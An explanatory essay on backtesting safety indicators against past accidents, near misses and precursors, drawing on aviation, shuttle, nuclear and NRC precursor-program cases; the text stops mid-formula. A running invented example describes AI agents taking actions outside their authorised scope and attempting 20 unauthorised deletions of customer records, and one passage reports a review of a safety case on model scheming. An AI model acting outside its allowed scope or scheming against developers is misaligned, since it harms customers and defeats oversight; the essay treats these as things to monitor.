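# Testing Safety Indicators Against Past Accidents, Precursors and Incidents

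## What it means to test a safety indicator on the past

A safety indicator is a quantity that an organisation measures while it runs a hazardous system, to learn whether the system is still as safe as its designers believed. Nuclear operators, airlines and chemical companies watch such indicators because major accidents are rare, and a plant can go for decades without one while its safeguards decay. The same rarity makes the indicators hard to check, since an operator may follow one for ten years without finding out whether it would rise before a disaster. One way to check an indicator is a backtest, in which the tester works out what it would have shown in the past and compares those readings with the accidents and near misses that happened.

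### The safety case and its assumptions

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. In aviation, rail and nuclear energy, operators keep one for as long as the system runs. *Quick Look At Redefining Safety* (Koopman, 2025) also ties the definition to a specific operating environment, so an argument about a car on dry motorways does not carry over to icy lanes. The argument has one broad claim at the top. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) gives an example: "AI System X is acceptably safe for document summarisation within approved enterprise environments." Narrower claims support the broad claim, and test results, analyses and operating records support the narrower ones.

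An assumption is a statement that the argument needs but the evidence does not settle, usually about how the machine, the people or the surroundings will behave in use. *A Systems Approach to Risk Management Through Leading Safety Indicators* (Leveson, 2015) gives examples of assumptions that start out true and later become false, such as when operators begin to take shortcuts or switch off safety devices, or when the airspace grows more crowded than the designers of an air traffic control system expected. Other assumptions are wrong from the start. The designers of the space shuttle's boosters assumed that the redundant O-rings sealing the joints would fail independently of each other. Engineers disproved this many years before the Challenger accident, but nobody entered the finding in the database at the centre where managers made the launch decision.

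AI developers have also begun to write safety cases, and the same weakness appears in them. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) examines Google DeepMind's argument that a model lacks the ability to scheme against its developers. The reviewers ask for explicit conditions under which such a case no longer holds, in terms of model versions, deployment contexts and capability thresholds. They write that without some such mechanism, even a well-built case "degrades silently" as the system and its environment change.

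### How an indicator attaches to a claim

The clearest account of the link between an indicator and safety comes from self-driving cars, where the standard UL 4600 requires safety performance indicators. *A More Precise Definition for ANSI/UL 4600 Safety Performance Indicators (SPIs)* (Koopman and Kane, 2021) defines an SPI as a metric plus a threshold, attached to a particular claim in the safety case. The indicator fires, meaning it gives a warning, when the metric crosses the threshold. The metric is not enough by itself. For example, whether it is acceptable for a camera to miss 1% of objects depends on how much the safety case says the other sensors make up for it. The metric must also bear on a safety claim, and smooth cornering, though it pleases passengers, may have nothing to do with crashes.

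An indicator's threshold deserves as much scrutiny as its metric. Before the 1984 gas release at the Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, one of the worst industrial accidents in history, staff turned off the refrigeration unit that kept the chemical cool and raised the threshold of the high-temperature alarm to match. Leveson points out that this removed any chance of an early warning from rising temperature.

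Herd and Heinemann (2026), in *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments*, work through a small example in full. Their system has to detect the traffic cones around motorway roadworks. The claim is that the detector performs well enough, and the evidence is a test in which it found 2,334 cones and missed 106, a detection rate of 95.66%. The argument depends on the assumption that real roadworks will resemble the test data. To monitor that assumption, they compute the share of nearby cones that the detector missed in each video frame and count a violation whenever the share exceeds a threshold. They did this in a simulator, where the position of every cone is known. On a real road, someone would first have to establish where the cones were, and many indicators that seem simple have the same problem.

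These writers disagree about how a violation affects the claim. For Koopman and Kane, it falsifies the claim and the argument needs repair, although they leave room for chance. If a company has allowed for one incident of some type per 100 million kilometres, a single incident may be the one it allowed for, and only the history of the whole fleet can show whether it is. Herd and Heinemann instead lower their confidence by degrees. In a window with *r* frames that met the threshold and *s* that violated it, they assign belief *r*/(*r*+*s*+2), disbelief *s*/(*r*+*s*+2) and uncertainty 2/(*r*+*s*+2), then use the result to raise or cut confidence in the claim. The size of the cut depends on an update rule that they designed to react quickly to violations, and the rule uses no record of past accidents. A backtest can supply that record by showing what followed earlier firings, and so how much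 concern the next one warrants.

An invented example has the same parts with less engineering. A company runs AI agents, which are programs built on a language model that carry out tasks by reading files, sending messages and changing records. Each session has an authorised scope, meaning the accounts, files and tools that the agent may touch. The company's safety case depends on the assumption that agents stay within this scope. To track that assumption, staff count the actions outside the scope each week and express them per 10,000 sessions, so that busy and slow weeks can be compared. The indicator fires when this rate exceeds a set threshold. A single action outside the scope may do no harm. The company is most worried that an agent will wipe a customer's records, and it wants to know whether the weekly rate would rise before that happened.

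### Leading and lagging indicators, precursors and near misses

Safety engineers sort indicators into leading and lagging. According to the human factors briefing note *Performance indicators*, leading indicators measure the adequacy of risk controls before a problem occurs, while lagging indicators are evidence of how the controls performed once one has occurred. For a self-driving car, Koopman and Kane classify pedestrians missed by a single sensor as a leading indicator and collisions as a lagging one.

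Hopkins (2009), in *Thinking about process safety indicators*, finds the distinction between leading and lagging indicators "rather more problematic" than its frequent use would suggest. Herd and Heinemann, for instance, list interventions by human drivers among the lagging indicators, yet a driver who grabs the wheel may have prevented a collision. The fictional company's count is similarly ambiguous. Each counted action is a failure of the scope control, so the count is a lagging indicator for that control, but it may also be a leading indicator of a serious loss. Leveson defines a leading indicator as a warning sign that a safety-related assumption is broken or dangerously weak and that someone must act to prevent an accident. This definition is more useful for a backtest because it specifies what the indicator should detect.

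A precursor is a condition, event or sequence that precedes and can lead to an accident. The National Academy of Engineering's *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (2004) deliberately defines the term about as broadly, but notes that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission reserves it for events above a set severity. A strict cut-off can exclude dangerous events that nobody anticipated, while a loose one can produce so many false alarms that analysts come to see little value in the reports.

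A near miss is an event in which part of an accident sequence occurred but no accident followed. One happened at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio about a year and a half before the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island. A relief valve stuck open, and staff misread the signals for a time, much as the operators at Three Mile Island later did. Management documented the event and learned from it but shared nothing outside the plant. In a backtest, a reference event is any past accident, incident or precursor against which the tester checks the indicator.

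### Three claims in "it would have warned us"

After an accident, people go back through the records and usually find something. Leveson writes that there are always warning signs before a major accident, though often nobody can read them as such until afterwards. Someone then remarks of an indicator that it would have warned us. The remark can mean three different things:

- The indicator moved before the accident.
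- It moved more than it does in quiet periods, which are stretches of operation that no reference event followed.
- It moved early enough, and clearly enough, for someone to act.

Movement in an indicator before an accident is the easiest thing to show, but it is weak evidence alone because a noisy indicator is always moving. The space shuttle Columbia broke up in 2003 after insulating foam from the external tank had pierced its heat protection during launch. The National Academy of Engineering reports foam strikes on 65 of the 79 shuttle missions with usable photographs. An alarm for any foam strike would therefore have gone off on about four in five of those missions, and nearly all of them returned safely. The strikes were precursors, and a risk study published ten years before the accident had concluded that they merited attention. But NASA could not tell which flight was in danger just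 from knowing that foam had struck it. An indicator would have needed more detail, such as where the foam hit and how hard.

A study of honeybees shows how much the three claims can differ. Theory predicts that a system close to collapse recovers more slowly from small disturbances, so its readings should vary more (higher variance) and each should be more like the one before (higher autocorrelation). Proverbio, Weinans and colleagues (2026), in *Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings*, tested this on temperature records from ten hives in northern Italy. Five were infested with mites and collapsed. Beekeepers treated the other five, which survived. Variance and autocorrelation often rose in the hives that collapsed, as predicted, so a study of those five alone could have reported success.

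The indicators often rose in the healthy hives too. The researchers scored each one on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation of the collapsed and surviving hives scores 1. On daily averages, variance scored 0.32 and autocorrelation 0.48. The best score, 0.66, came from a falling mean temperature in readings taken every 20 minutes. The researchers then chose the alarm threshold for that indicator that best separated the groups in the same data, which makes its performance look better than it is. With the 20-minute readings, the alarm went off in all ten hives. With daily averages, it went off in three of the five that collapsed and all five that survived. As the researchers acknowledge, ten hives are too few for precise estimates, but they are enough to show that a signal can appear before every collapse and still carry almost no information about which hive will collapse.

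The researchers also could not measure lead time, the time from an alarm to the collapse, because nobody had recorded exactly when colonies collapsed. Some alarms came weeks before the autumn shift in hive temperature, which might give a beekeeper time to intervene. In the researchers' simulations of a declining colony, the theoretical signals became statistically reliable only after about 1,600 days of data, far longer than a colony typically lives.

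An indicator can rise before a collapse even when conditions are not deteriorating. In *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy*, Boettiger and Hastings (2012) simulated an animal population in constant conditions and picked out 266 runs that happened to collapse by chance. Variance and autocorrelation tended to rise more just before those collapses than in runs under the same conditions that survived, so these indicators pass even a comparison with quiet periods. But the rise was part of the chance decline itself, and at the moment of any forecast the population was still more likely to recover than to die out. Anyone who studies only systems known to have failed will tend to count such cases as successful warnings.

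To prevent an accident, a signal must come early enough and people must act on it. Two years before the Bhopal release, an audit had noted most of the practices that led to it, from leaking valves to bad pressure gauges, but Union Carbide did not make sure that the plant fixed them. Too many signals can also keep people from acting. NASA was collecting 600 metrics a month on the shuttle programme just before the loss of Columbia, and according to Leveson none of them helped to predict it. She had written in *A Systems Thinking Approach to Leading Indicators in the Petrochemical Industry* (2013) that there are always many signals that no accident follows. At the fictional company, the obstacle could be the reporting schedule. If staff compile the count on Monday for the week before, a rise that starts on Wednesday cannot warn them of a loss on Friday, however sharp it looks on the chart afterwards.

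### The four outcomes

For any stretch of past operation, the indicator either fired or stayed silent, and a reference event either followed or did not.

| | A reference event followed | No reference event followed |
|---|---|---|
| **The indicator fired** | Hit | False alarm |
| **The indicator stayed silent** | Miss | Correct silence |

The hit rate is the share of reference events before which the indicator fired, and the false-alarm rate is the share of quiet periods in which it fired. The phrase "it would have warned us" describes only one hit. A tester has to count all the hits, misses, false alarms and quiet periods in which the indicator did not fire.

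Lowering an indicator's alarm threshold produces more hits but also more false alarms, so a hit rate means little without the false-alarm rate at the same threshold. In *Quantifying Limits to Detection of Early Warning for Critical Transitions* (2012), Boettiger and Hastings recommend plotting the two rates against each other across all thresholds before relying on any warning signal. The plot also shows when the data are too limited to support one.

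The tester has to fix how soon an event must follow a firing for the firing to count as correct, because without a limit, almost every firing is eventually followed by some accident. Where an indicator was already in use, a firing may also have led someone to prevent the accident, and the case is then recorded as a false alarm even though the indicator worked.

### The steps of a backtest

1. **Choose the events.** The tester lists the past accidents, incidents and precursors that will serve as reference events, with the reason for each, before looking at how the indicator behaved around them.
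2. **Reconstruct the readings.** From logs and documents of the period, the tester computes what the indicator would have shown, using only information that existed then. Anything later is look-ahead. If the fictional company's investigators decided months after an incident that certain actions had been out of scope, those actions do not belong in the count that staff would have seen that week.
3. **Compare with quiet periods.** The tester runs the same calculation over stretches that no reference event followed. Dividing the hit rate by the false-alarm rate gives the likelihood ratio, which measures how far a firing should raise the odds of an accident.
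4. **Guard against hindsight.** People who know how a story ended judge the ending more foreseeable than it was (hindsight bias), and they can adjust an indicator until it catches every accident they know about and fails on new ones, which is overfitting. One safeguard is to set aside some held-out events and keep them away from whoever designs the indicator.
5. **Test forward.** With the metric and threshold frozen, the organisation runs the indicator on operations that had not yet taken place when it was designed, and records every firing and every silence.
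6. **Decide.** The organisation settles whether the indicator may support a claim in the safety case, should only prompt an investigation, or should go. It also names the person who must act when the indicator fires and the action that person takes.

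## Choosing the past events to test against

A backtest begins with a list of reference events, and there are seldom enough accidents to fill it. If an airline has had one fatal crash in thirty years, an indicator's hit rate over that period can only be 0% or 100%. Testers therefore add precursors, which are much more common. They then have to decide which events count as precursors, and how much they can learn about accidents from events that ended harmlessly.

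### The Accident Precursors Project

The National Academy of Engineering, which advises the US government, took up these questions in 2003, the year of the Columbia disaster. Its seven-month Accident Precursors Project centred on a two-day workshop in Washington, where specialists from aerospace, aviation, chemicals, health care and nuclear power compared how their industries detect and use precursors. The project's committee wanted to document and promote good methods, and to understand what companies and government could each contribute. Its 2004 report contains eleven findings, each with a recommendation.

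The committee chose its broad definition to encourage discussion of the alternatives. It described precursors loosely as the "building blocks" of accidents, and included equipment failures, human errors and outside events such as earthquakes. It distinguished events from general conditions, such as an organisation's culture, that may make accidents more likely without belonging to any particular accident sequence. A tester needs the same distinction, because checking whether an indicator moved beforehand requires a date, which a culture usually does not have.

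For organisations that run a precursor program, the committee recommended a tighter definition that everyone expected to report can readily understand. In the chemical industry, staff did not report some events that managers would have wanted to hear about, because the events did not match the program's definition. Other events go unreported because nobody has described normal operation well enough for a deviation to stand out. People also fear blame, hesitate to report a colleague or lack the time. Some companies prefer to hear of precursors by word of mouth, since a written record that they knew of a problem could increase their liability after an accident. Events that are unreported or reported only by word of mouth leave no record for a tester to find.

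A reporting system can also receive more reports than it can log. The Aviation Safety Reporting System, a confidential US scheme, was receiving about 2,900 reports a month and had the resources to log only 15 to 20% of them. An event may therefore be missing from a database only because nobody had time to enter it.

The committee recommended that organisations link their precursor programs to their existing hazard assessment, which analyses what can go wrong, through which sequences of failures, and how likely each sequence is. The assessment shows which events lie on a path to an accident and how far along it they are, so organisations can use it to rank them. They can also use the events to correct the assessment. For example, if it treats two failures as independent when they tend to happen together, precursors involving both will occur more often than it predicts.

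These recommendations rest on practitioners' experience. The committee firmly believed that precursor programs are often worth their cost, but it knew of no comprehensive study of their costs and benefits and acknowledged significant uncertainty about which approaches work best.

### Strict and wide definitions

A strict definition of a precursor might include only the complete failure of one safety system or the partial failure of two. It might instead require a minimum probability that the event would lead to an accident, as US nuclear regulators do. Either way, the list is short and every event on it is serious, but it can leave out relevant events. Tamuz (2004), in *Understanding Accident Precursors*, describes a near miss between aircraft at La Guardia Airport in New York that air traffic controllers did not report because it did not meet the technical definition of an "operational error".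 Events of the same kind can also be stored in different databases because they are labelled differently. When two aircraft came too close, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) filed the event as a controller's operational error or a pilot's deviation, depending on whom it held accountable, and stored the two separately. A tester who searched only one database would have missed part of the record.

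A wide definition catches more unforeseen events, but it also produces a long list in which many events would never have led to harm. Tamuz found that the aviation reporting scheme, which invites reports of anything that seems significant, could reveal previously unknown precursors, while the FAA's automatic monitoring, which uses precisely measured limits, mostly found familiar ones.

The National Academy of Engineering's committee sorted the resulting mistakes into two types, but its text and its table use the names "Type I" and "Type II" in opposite ways. Clearer names are "miss" for a dangerous event that nobody reports and "false alarm" for a harmless event that somebody reports. Here these terms describe mistakes in reporting events, but both mistakes also distort the hit rate and false-alarm rate of any indicator tested against the list.

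In an invented example, a dangerous event followed 10 of 100 weeks. The indicator fired in 8 of those 10 weeks and in 9 of the other 90. A strict list leaves out 5 of the 10 events. The indicator had fired before 4 of those 5, so the tester wrongly counts these 4 firings as false alarms. A wide list keeps all 10 events but adds 20 harmless ones, and the indicator fired before only 2 of those 20.

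| Event list | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 10 dangerous events | 8 of 10 (80%) | 9 of 90 (10%) | 8 |
| Too strict: 5 of the 10 | 4 of 5 (80%) | 13 of 95 (14%) | 5.8 |
| Too wide: the 10 and 20 harmless ones | 10 of 30 (33%) | 7 of 70 (10%) | 3.3 |

The indicator is the same in every row. With the strict list, its hits count as false alarms, and with the wide list, periods when it correctly gave no warning count as misses. A tester who saw only the last row might discard a useful indicator.

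The committee warned that it may be impossible to define reportable precursors precisely for new systems, or for systems without a quantitative risk analysis. The fictional company with its AI agents is in that position. It can start with a wide list, grade every event by severity and run the backtest at two or three severity cut-offs chosen beforehand. If the indicator does well at only one cut-off, the company should find out why before relying on the result. Even a strict list should allow for unexpected events, and the committee advised programs with high thresholds to accept new kinds of event that people judge to be severe.

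### Something failed, and the defences held

*Defining and Analyzing Precursors* (Corcoran, 2004) describes an accident, in shorthand, as a precursor plus whatever would have made it worse, minus whatever kept it from getting worse. A precursor therefore suggests both that the system is more dangerous than people thought, because something went wrong, and that the remaining defences work, because no accident followed. The National Academy of Engineering calls precursors inherently ambiguous for this reason, and people who look at the same event can reasonably disagree about how worried to be. At NASA, managers gradually came to see foam strikes as normal because shuttles kept landing safely after them.

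A rough formula separates the two parts:

accidents per year = precursors per year × share of precursors that the remaining defences fail to stop

Suppose that the fictional company requires a person to confirm any deletion of customer records. In one year its agents attempt 20 unauthorised deletions, and the confirmation step stops all of them. A step that failed 14% of the time would still stop 20 attempts in a row about 5% of the time (0.86 to the power of 20 is about 0.05), so the record is compatible with anything from almost no losses a year to nearly three. The record shows that agents attempt unauthorised deletions, but it is much weaker evidence of how well the confirmation step works.

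Precursors can stand in for accidents when the indicator measures the part of the sequence that failed. The company's count of out-of-scope actions tracks how its agents behave, so the 20 attempted deletions are suitable for testing it, even though no customer lost anything. They can't be used to test an indicator of the confirmation step, such as the share of requests that staff approve within a second, because that step worked every time. Testing that indicator requires events in which somebody approved a deletion they should have refused.

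Near misses that only luck kept from becoming accidents are the best substitutes for accidents. Corcoran mentions a steam pipe that broke at the Millstone nuclear plant in Connecticut while the workers were at lunch. Luck, not a defence, prevented injuries, so an indicator that would have changed before the break would also have changed before any injuries the break could have caused.

Corcoran goes further and argues that, as a general rule, minor infractions have the same causes as serious accidents, and that events at each step up in severity are about ten times rarer. If so, almost any precursor could substitute for an accident in a test. But he bases the ratio on anecdote and the shared causes on his experience of investigations, so a tester should check the claim for each type of event before relying on it. It is also better to report hit rates for accidents and precursors separately.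 An indicator that gave a warning before 32 of 40 precursors but not before the only accident has a combined hit rate of 78%, which hides the most important result.

### A near miss at United, a crash at TWA

On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 was approaching Dulles airport, near Washington, in cloud. A controller cleared it for the approach to runway 12 when it was 44 nautical miles away, and gave no altitude limit. The crew took the clearance as permission to descend at once to 1,800 feet. The chart set a minimum altitude of 3,400 feet until Round Hill, an intersection about 18 miles from the airport. The aircraft struck Mount Weather, 25 miles out, killing all 92 people aboard.

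The investigators learned that another crew had made the same mistake six weeks earlier. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Aircraft Accident Report Trans World Airlines, 727-231, Berryville, Virginia* (1975), that crew also descended to 1,800 feet before Round Hill but landed safely. They realised their error when they reviewed the approach afterwards, and they reported it through an anonymous program their airline had started that January. The FAA's *Trans World Airlines Flight 514, N54328* identifies the airline as United.

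United investigated and contacted the FAA's tower at Dulles. Its representative understood that controllers would in future give this clearance about 30 miles out and would watch the flights on radar when they had time. A flight 30 miles out is still on the far side of the mountain. United also had several of its pilots review the chart, and all of them read it correctly, so the airline saw no need to recommend anything to the FAA. It sent its own crews a notice reminding them that the words "cleared for approach" generally left them on their own. TWA's crews never received the notice. It might well have helped, since the TWA captain had noticed the 3,400-foot figure during the descent and decided it did not apply to him.

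United's near miss was one of several warnings. The US Air Force had questioned the FAA's approach procedures in 1967. TWA itself wrote to the FAA in July 1970, calling the ambiguity potentially disastrous. That December the FAA told controllers to guard against misinterpretation, but it cancelled the notice six months later. Half an hour before the crash, another crew received a similar clearance at Dulles, asked the controller about the minimum altitude and landed safely.

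Several organisations could have held an indicator, and each would have seen something different:

- **United** could have counted its crews' reports of early descents. The count went from zero to one in October, so a threshold of one report would have fired six weeks before the crash. But United's count could not have warned TWA, and it gave no idea how often other airlines' crews did the same thing.
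- **The FAA's controllers at Dulles** had radar that displayed the altitude of suitably equipped aircraft. They could have counted arrivals below 3,400 feet that had not yet reached Round Hill, which is the closest measure of the danger. The NTSB found that the FAA had not used this capability to keep descending aircraft clear of the ground. The count would have needed some care, because controllers could properly send aircraft below the charted minimums in some areas, and because Round Hill was missing from their radar maps.
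- **FAA headquarters** could have counted complaints about the wording of clearances. That indicator would have moved as early as 1967. It could have justified rewriting the procedure, but it could not have singled out Dulles or December 1974.

At the NTSB's hearing, FAA witnesses said they had not been aware of any potential misunderstanding. The board concluded that the evidence did not support their testimony and listed the FAA's failure to act in time as a contributing factor.

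United's near miss is a good reference event for the radar count because the crew's report revealed it independently of the radar. The near miss cannot test the count of United's reports, because that count includes the same report and would score a hit by definition.

### A stuck valve at Davis-Besse, a meltdown at Three Mile Island

Accounts differ on whether Three Mile Island could have learned from earlier incidents, such as the stuck relief valve that staff at Davis-Besse misread in 1977. The National Academy of Engineering, drawing on James Chiles's book *Inviting Disaster*, concludes that managers at Three Mile Island could not have learned from the Davis-Besse incident. Carroll (2004), in *Knowledge Management in High-Hazard Industries*, writes that information from similar incidents at other plants was available before the accident, as were records of recurrent trouble with the same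 equipment at Three Mile Island and criticisms of the operators' training, but that the plant and the industry did not build this information into their working practices.

Carroll does not name Davis-Besse, so both accounts may be accurate, but the difference determines which readings a backtest can legitimately use. If word of the 1977 event never left Davis-Besse, a count kept at Three Mile Island could not have included it, and adding it now would be look-ahead. If word had reached Three Mile Island, a count could have included it, and the failure was that nobody kept one. The tester has to establish when each organisation learned of an event, as well as when it happened.

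In the 1979 accident, a relief valve stuck open and the water in the reactor fell until it no longer covered the core. The control room display showed the position of the valve's switch, not of the valve itself. The operators' training had cautioned them against overfilling the reactor, and they reduced the flow of water into it when it needed more. Corcoran writes that few reactor engineers, if any, would have believed beforehand that operators could fail to recognise an open valve.

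A count of stuck relief valves could have shown a change at Three Mile Island, if the plant had tracked its own recurrent faults, or across the industry, if a body had pooled reports from every plant. The nuclear companies founded such a body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, only after the accident. Either count would have missed how long the operators took to recognise the stuck valve, which made Davis-Besse so close a parallel. That time was the more telling measure, because a stuck valve is far less dangerous if the operators recognise it quickly. A log that recorded only "relief valve stuck open, repaired" would have omitted that time, and a hazard assessment that assumed the operators would respond correctly would have given nobody a reason to record it.

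### Rules for the event list

The tester should write the inclusion rule before collecting events. It should state the period, the organisations, the records to search, the kind of loss, and how far towards that loss an event must have gone. The fictional company might include every case in the past two years in which an agent deleted or overwrote customer records without authority, or tried to but was stopped, whatever the cause and however quickly staff restored the data. The hazard assessment supplies the known paths to that loss. The rule can also admit events that fit no known path but that reviewers judge severe.

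The list should then be final before anyone looks at an indicator. Ideally the person who compiles it has not seen the readings. Borderline cases are common, and small choices can change the results. In the invented 100-week example, dropping the two events the indicator failed to precede would raise the hit rate from 80% to 100% and the likelihood ratio from 8 to about 10. Each exclusion might look reasonable on its own. If an event comes to light later, the tester can add it with a date and a reason, and report the results with and without it.

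The list must include events found by means other than the indicator. If the company tests its count of out-of-scope actions only on incidents that the count revealed, every one will be a hit. It should also search for incidents in customer complaints, requests to restore data from backups, audits, and accounts from other companies that use similar agents.

Reports alone give a distorted picture of past events. Bagian (2004), in *The Opportunity of Precursors*, describes a patient whom a magnetic resonance scanner pinned in place because the "sandbags" steadying him contained magnetic particles. The US Department of Veterans Affairs, where Bagian ran the patient safety centre, had never received a report like it, but when staff visited hospitals and asked, they found that similar problems were quite common. The mix of reports can also change without any change in safety. Close calls made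 up 0.05% of the department's reports under its old system and 95% under a new one that emphasised them. A tester who combined the two periods would mistake this change of policy for a sharp rise in close calls.

Each entry should record the event's mechanism: what made it possible, what set it off, what made it worse, and what kept it from being worse still. Investigators often neglect the last of these. Corcoran cites the US submarine *Squalus*, which sank in water shallow enough for rescuers to save half the crew. The investigation paid too little attention to that depth and did not lead the navy to advise captains to test their boats in shallower water, and the *Thresher* later sank with everyone aboard.

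Events with the same label can have different mechanisms. The veterans' hospitals had assumed that surgery on the wrong part of the body came mainly from confusing left and right. When they examined the cases, they found that operating on the wrong patient was almost as large a problem. The wrong patient was often someone due for a similar procedure by the same surgeon that day. The number of unmarked surgical sites might rise before left-right errors, but there is no reason to expect it to rise before patient mix-ups.

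The tester can then judge the indicator on the events that involve the mechanism it is supposed to detect, while keeping the other events on the list. If six of the company's ten data losses came from a faulty backup script and four from agents that exceeded their scope, even a perfect count of out-of-scope actions could have given warning of only the four losses caused by agents, so the company would need a different indicator for the script.

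## Scoring precursors by risk in US nuclear power

A list of precursors is more useful when each entry includes a measure of its severity. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has worked on such a measure since 1979, in its Accident Sequence Precursor program. For each troubling event at a reactor, analysts estimate the probability that it would have led to core damage, given what had already failed and what still worked. Someone testing an indicator on US nuclear plants can therefore use dozens of scored events instead of one accident. However, the scores come from a model of the plant, and the NRC and the industry argued at length about their value in 1982 and 1983.

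### Origins in the review of WASH-1400

In 1975 the NRC completed the Reactor Safety Study (WASH-1400), the first probabilistic risk assessment of commercial nuclear power. In such an assessment, analysts list the events that could upset a plant, trace the further failures that would have to follow before the fuel overheated, and multiply the probabilities along each path. The Lewis Committee, an independent group, reviewed the study in 1978 and wanted the NRC to make more use of operating experience and to analyse precursors, as they occurred, with the methods of WASH-1400 (Sattison 2004, *Nuclear Accident Precursor Assessment*). The NRC set up a program to do this in the summer of 1979, a few months after the accident at Three Mile Island.

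Sattison thinks the program's timing was unfortunate. The NRC urgently wanted to know whether more accidents like Three Mile Island were coming, so the program concentrated on how close each event had come to core damage. It gave less attention to which kinds of precursor happen most often, which would have shown where plants were weak.

The NRC defines a precursor more narrowly than the National Academy of Engineering does, because its definition refers to a single outcome. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Accident Sequence Precursors for Nuclear Reactors* quotes the definition as an observed event or condition that could result in core damage "when combined with one or more postulated events". Analysts are limited in what they can postulate, because if they assumed that the reactor vessel had burst, every event at a plant would become a precursor.

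### From a plant's report to a score

Federal rules require nuclear plant operators to send the NRC a licensee event report when a plant departs from the basis of its licence or when a safety function fails or degrades. These reports form a more complete record than most other industries have. Sattison describes compliance as "virtually absolute", because NRC inspectors work at every site and the penalties are severe.

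NRC staff first check each report against a set of screening criteria and drop most of them. According to the NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program*, they take the risk estimate for each remaining event from the agency's inspection process if inspectors have already rated the fault. Otherwise they calculate the risk themselves with a computer model of the plant. They do this when the event disrupted the reactor's operation, when two faults overlapped, or when inspectors found no failing by the operator to rate.

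Hunter (2025) reports in *U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* that plants issued 165 event reports in 2024. NRC staff screened out 141 and analysed 24. Sixteen fell short of the threshold, and the other eight produced nine precursors, because one report covered both reactors at Susquehanna in Pennsylvania. A tenth precursor, a diesel generator failure at Waterford in Louisiana, came from an inspection, and the plant had issued no event report for it. Six of the ten involved backup diesel generators or the equipment that serves them.

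### Two probabilities

The score takes one of two forms, depending on whether something upset the reactor or a piece of safety equipment was merely unavailable.

The conditional core damage probability is the probability that an initiating event, such as an unplanned shutdown or the loss of grid power, leads to core damage, given any failures that accompanied it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a plant loses grid power. Each of its two backup generators fails 3% of the time, and both fail 0.1% of the time. If both fail, the operators have a 98% chance of cooling the core by other means until power returns. The score is 0.001 × 0.02, or 2 × 10⁻⁵. If one generator had already been out for repair, the plant would have depended on the other, and the score would have been 0.03 × 0.02, or 6 × 10⁻⁴, thirty times higher. The calculation leaves out how often the grid fails because the score assumes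 that it has failed.

The increase in core damage probability applies to a degraded condition, in which equipment was broken or out of service but nothing called on it. Every plant runs some risk even with everything in order, so analysts count only the extra risk, over the time that the condition lasted:

increase = (core damage frequency with the fault − normal core damage frequency) × duration in years

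Suppose that a plant's normal core damage frequency is 1.0 × 10⁻⁵ a year, and that it rises to 2.0 × 10⁻⁵ with one backup generator out of service. Staff discover that the generator could not have run at any time in the past 92 days. The outage raised the probability of core damage by 1.0 × 10⁻⁵ × 92/365, or 2.5 × 10⁻⁶. This exceeds the precursor threshold of 10⁻⁶, so the outage counts as a precursor. At the same frequencies, an outage would have to last at least 37 days to qualify.

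| Score | The program's term | Inspection colour |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ or more | Significant precursor | Red |
| 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | Important precursor | Red |
| 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | Precursor | Yellow |
| 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | Precursor | White |
| Below 10⁻⁶ | Not a precursor | Green |

The threshold for an initiating event is 10⁻⁶ or a score calculated for the plant, whichever is higher. Analysts calculate that score by assuming that the plant permanently loses both the water supply that normally carries heat away from the reactor and the condenser that receives the steam, while all its safety equipment works. Since 1988 this rule has kept ordinary shutdowns off the list.

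Because the threshold varies by plant, the label "precursor" is also inconsistent. In March 2024 a transformer at Waterford failed and caught fire. The reactor shut down, the fire wrecked a second transformer, and half of the plant's safety equipment had to run on a diesel generator. Analysts scored the event at 6 × 10⁻⁶, below Waterford's threshold of 1.8 × 10⁻⁵, so it was not a precursor. In July, a loss of grid power at South Texas 1 scored lower, at 4 × 10⁻⁶, but counted as a precursor. A tester should work from the scores, including those of events that analysts rejected, and apply one cut-off to every plant.

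### Ten years of scores

NRC staff identified 74 precursors between 2015 and 2024, the lowest total for any ten-year period since the program began. None led to core damage. Two had risk scores of 10⁻⁴ or higher, and both were losses of grid power. Hunter estimates these two account for about 65% of the risk from all 74.

The yearly rate of precursors showed no statistically significant trend over the decade, either overall or in most of the subgroups Hunter tested. The exception was boiling-water reactors, one of the two US designs, where precursors became less frequent (p = 0.05). With nine groups tested, one result at that level could easily occur by chance.

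Hunter takes the absence of rising trends as a sign that the operators' risk management and the NRC's oversight are effective. About seven events a year are too few to support that conclusion, because a moderate rise would be hard to tell from ordinary variation. For example, diesel generator failures produced 16 precursors in the three years to 2024, equaling the record set in 1990–1992, yet their ten-year trend is not statistically significant (p = 0.2).

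The NRC released the next edition, the *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2025 Annual Report* (2026), on 16 June 2026. The agency also uses significant precursors in its yearly report to Congress on abnormal occurrences. According to a Federal Register notice (2026), no event at a commercial nuclear power plant met the criteria for an abnormal occurrence in fiscal 2025.

Comparisons across longer periods are more likely to mislead. Sattison considers it inappropriate to read overall risk trends from the program's reports up to 1997, because the screening rules and the models changed so often. For example, 23 of the 63 precursors that analysts listed in 1985 scored below 10⁻⁶, and from 1987 the main list excluded events that small. A plot of the published totals would therefore show a fall caused by the new rule.

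### The 1982 estimate and the dispute over it

In the program's first study, *Precursors to Potential Severe Core Damage Accidents*, Minarick and Kukielka (1982) also tried to check the risk models against experience. They screened about 19,400 event reports from 1969 to 1979, chose 529 for detailed review, and identified 169 precursors. They classed the 52 precursors with scores of 10⁻³ or more as significant.

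They took many of their failure rates from the reports themselves. If staff could have repaired a failed system quickly from the control room, it counted as a tenth of a failure. If they would have had to go to the equipment, it counted as half. The analysts then traced each precursor through standard diagrams of what could follow from four kinds of upset: loss of the main water supply, loss of grid power, a small leak of coolant and a broken steam line. Finally they combined the scores into a frequency for the whole industry. In outline:

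core damage frequency = sum of the scores ÷ years of reactor operation

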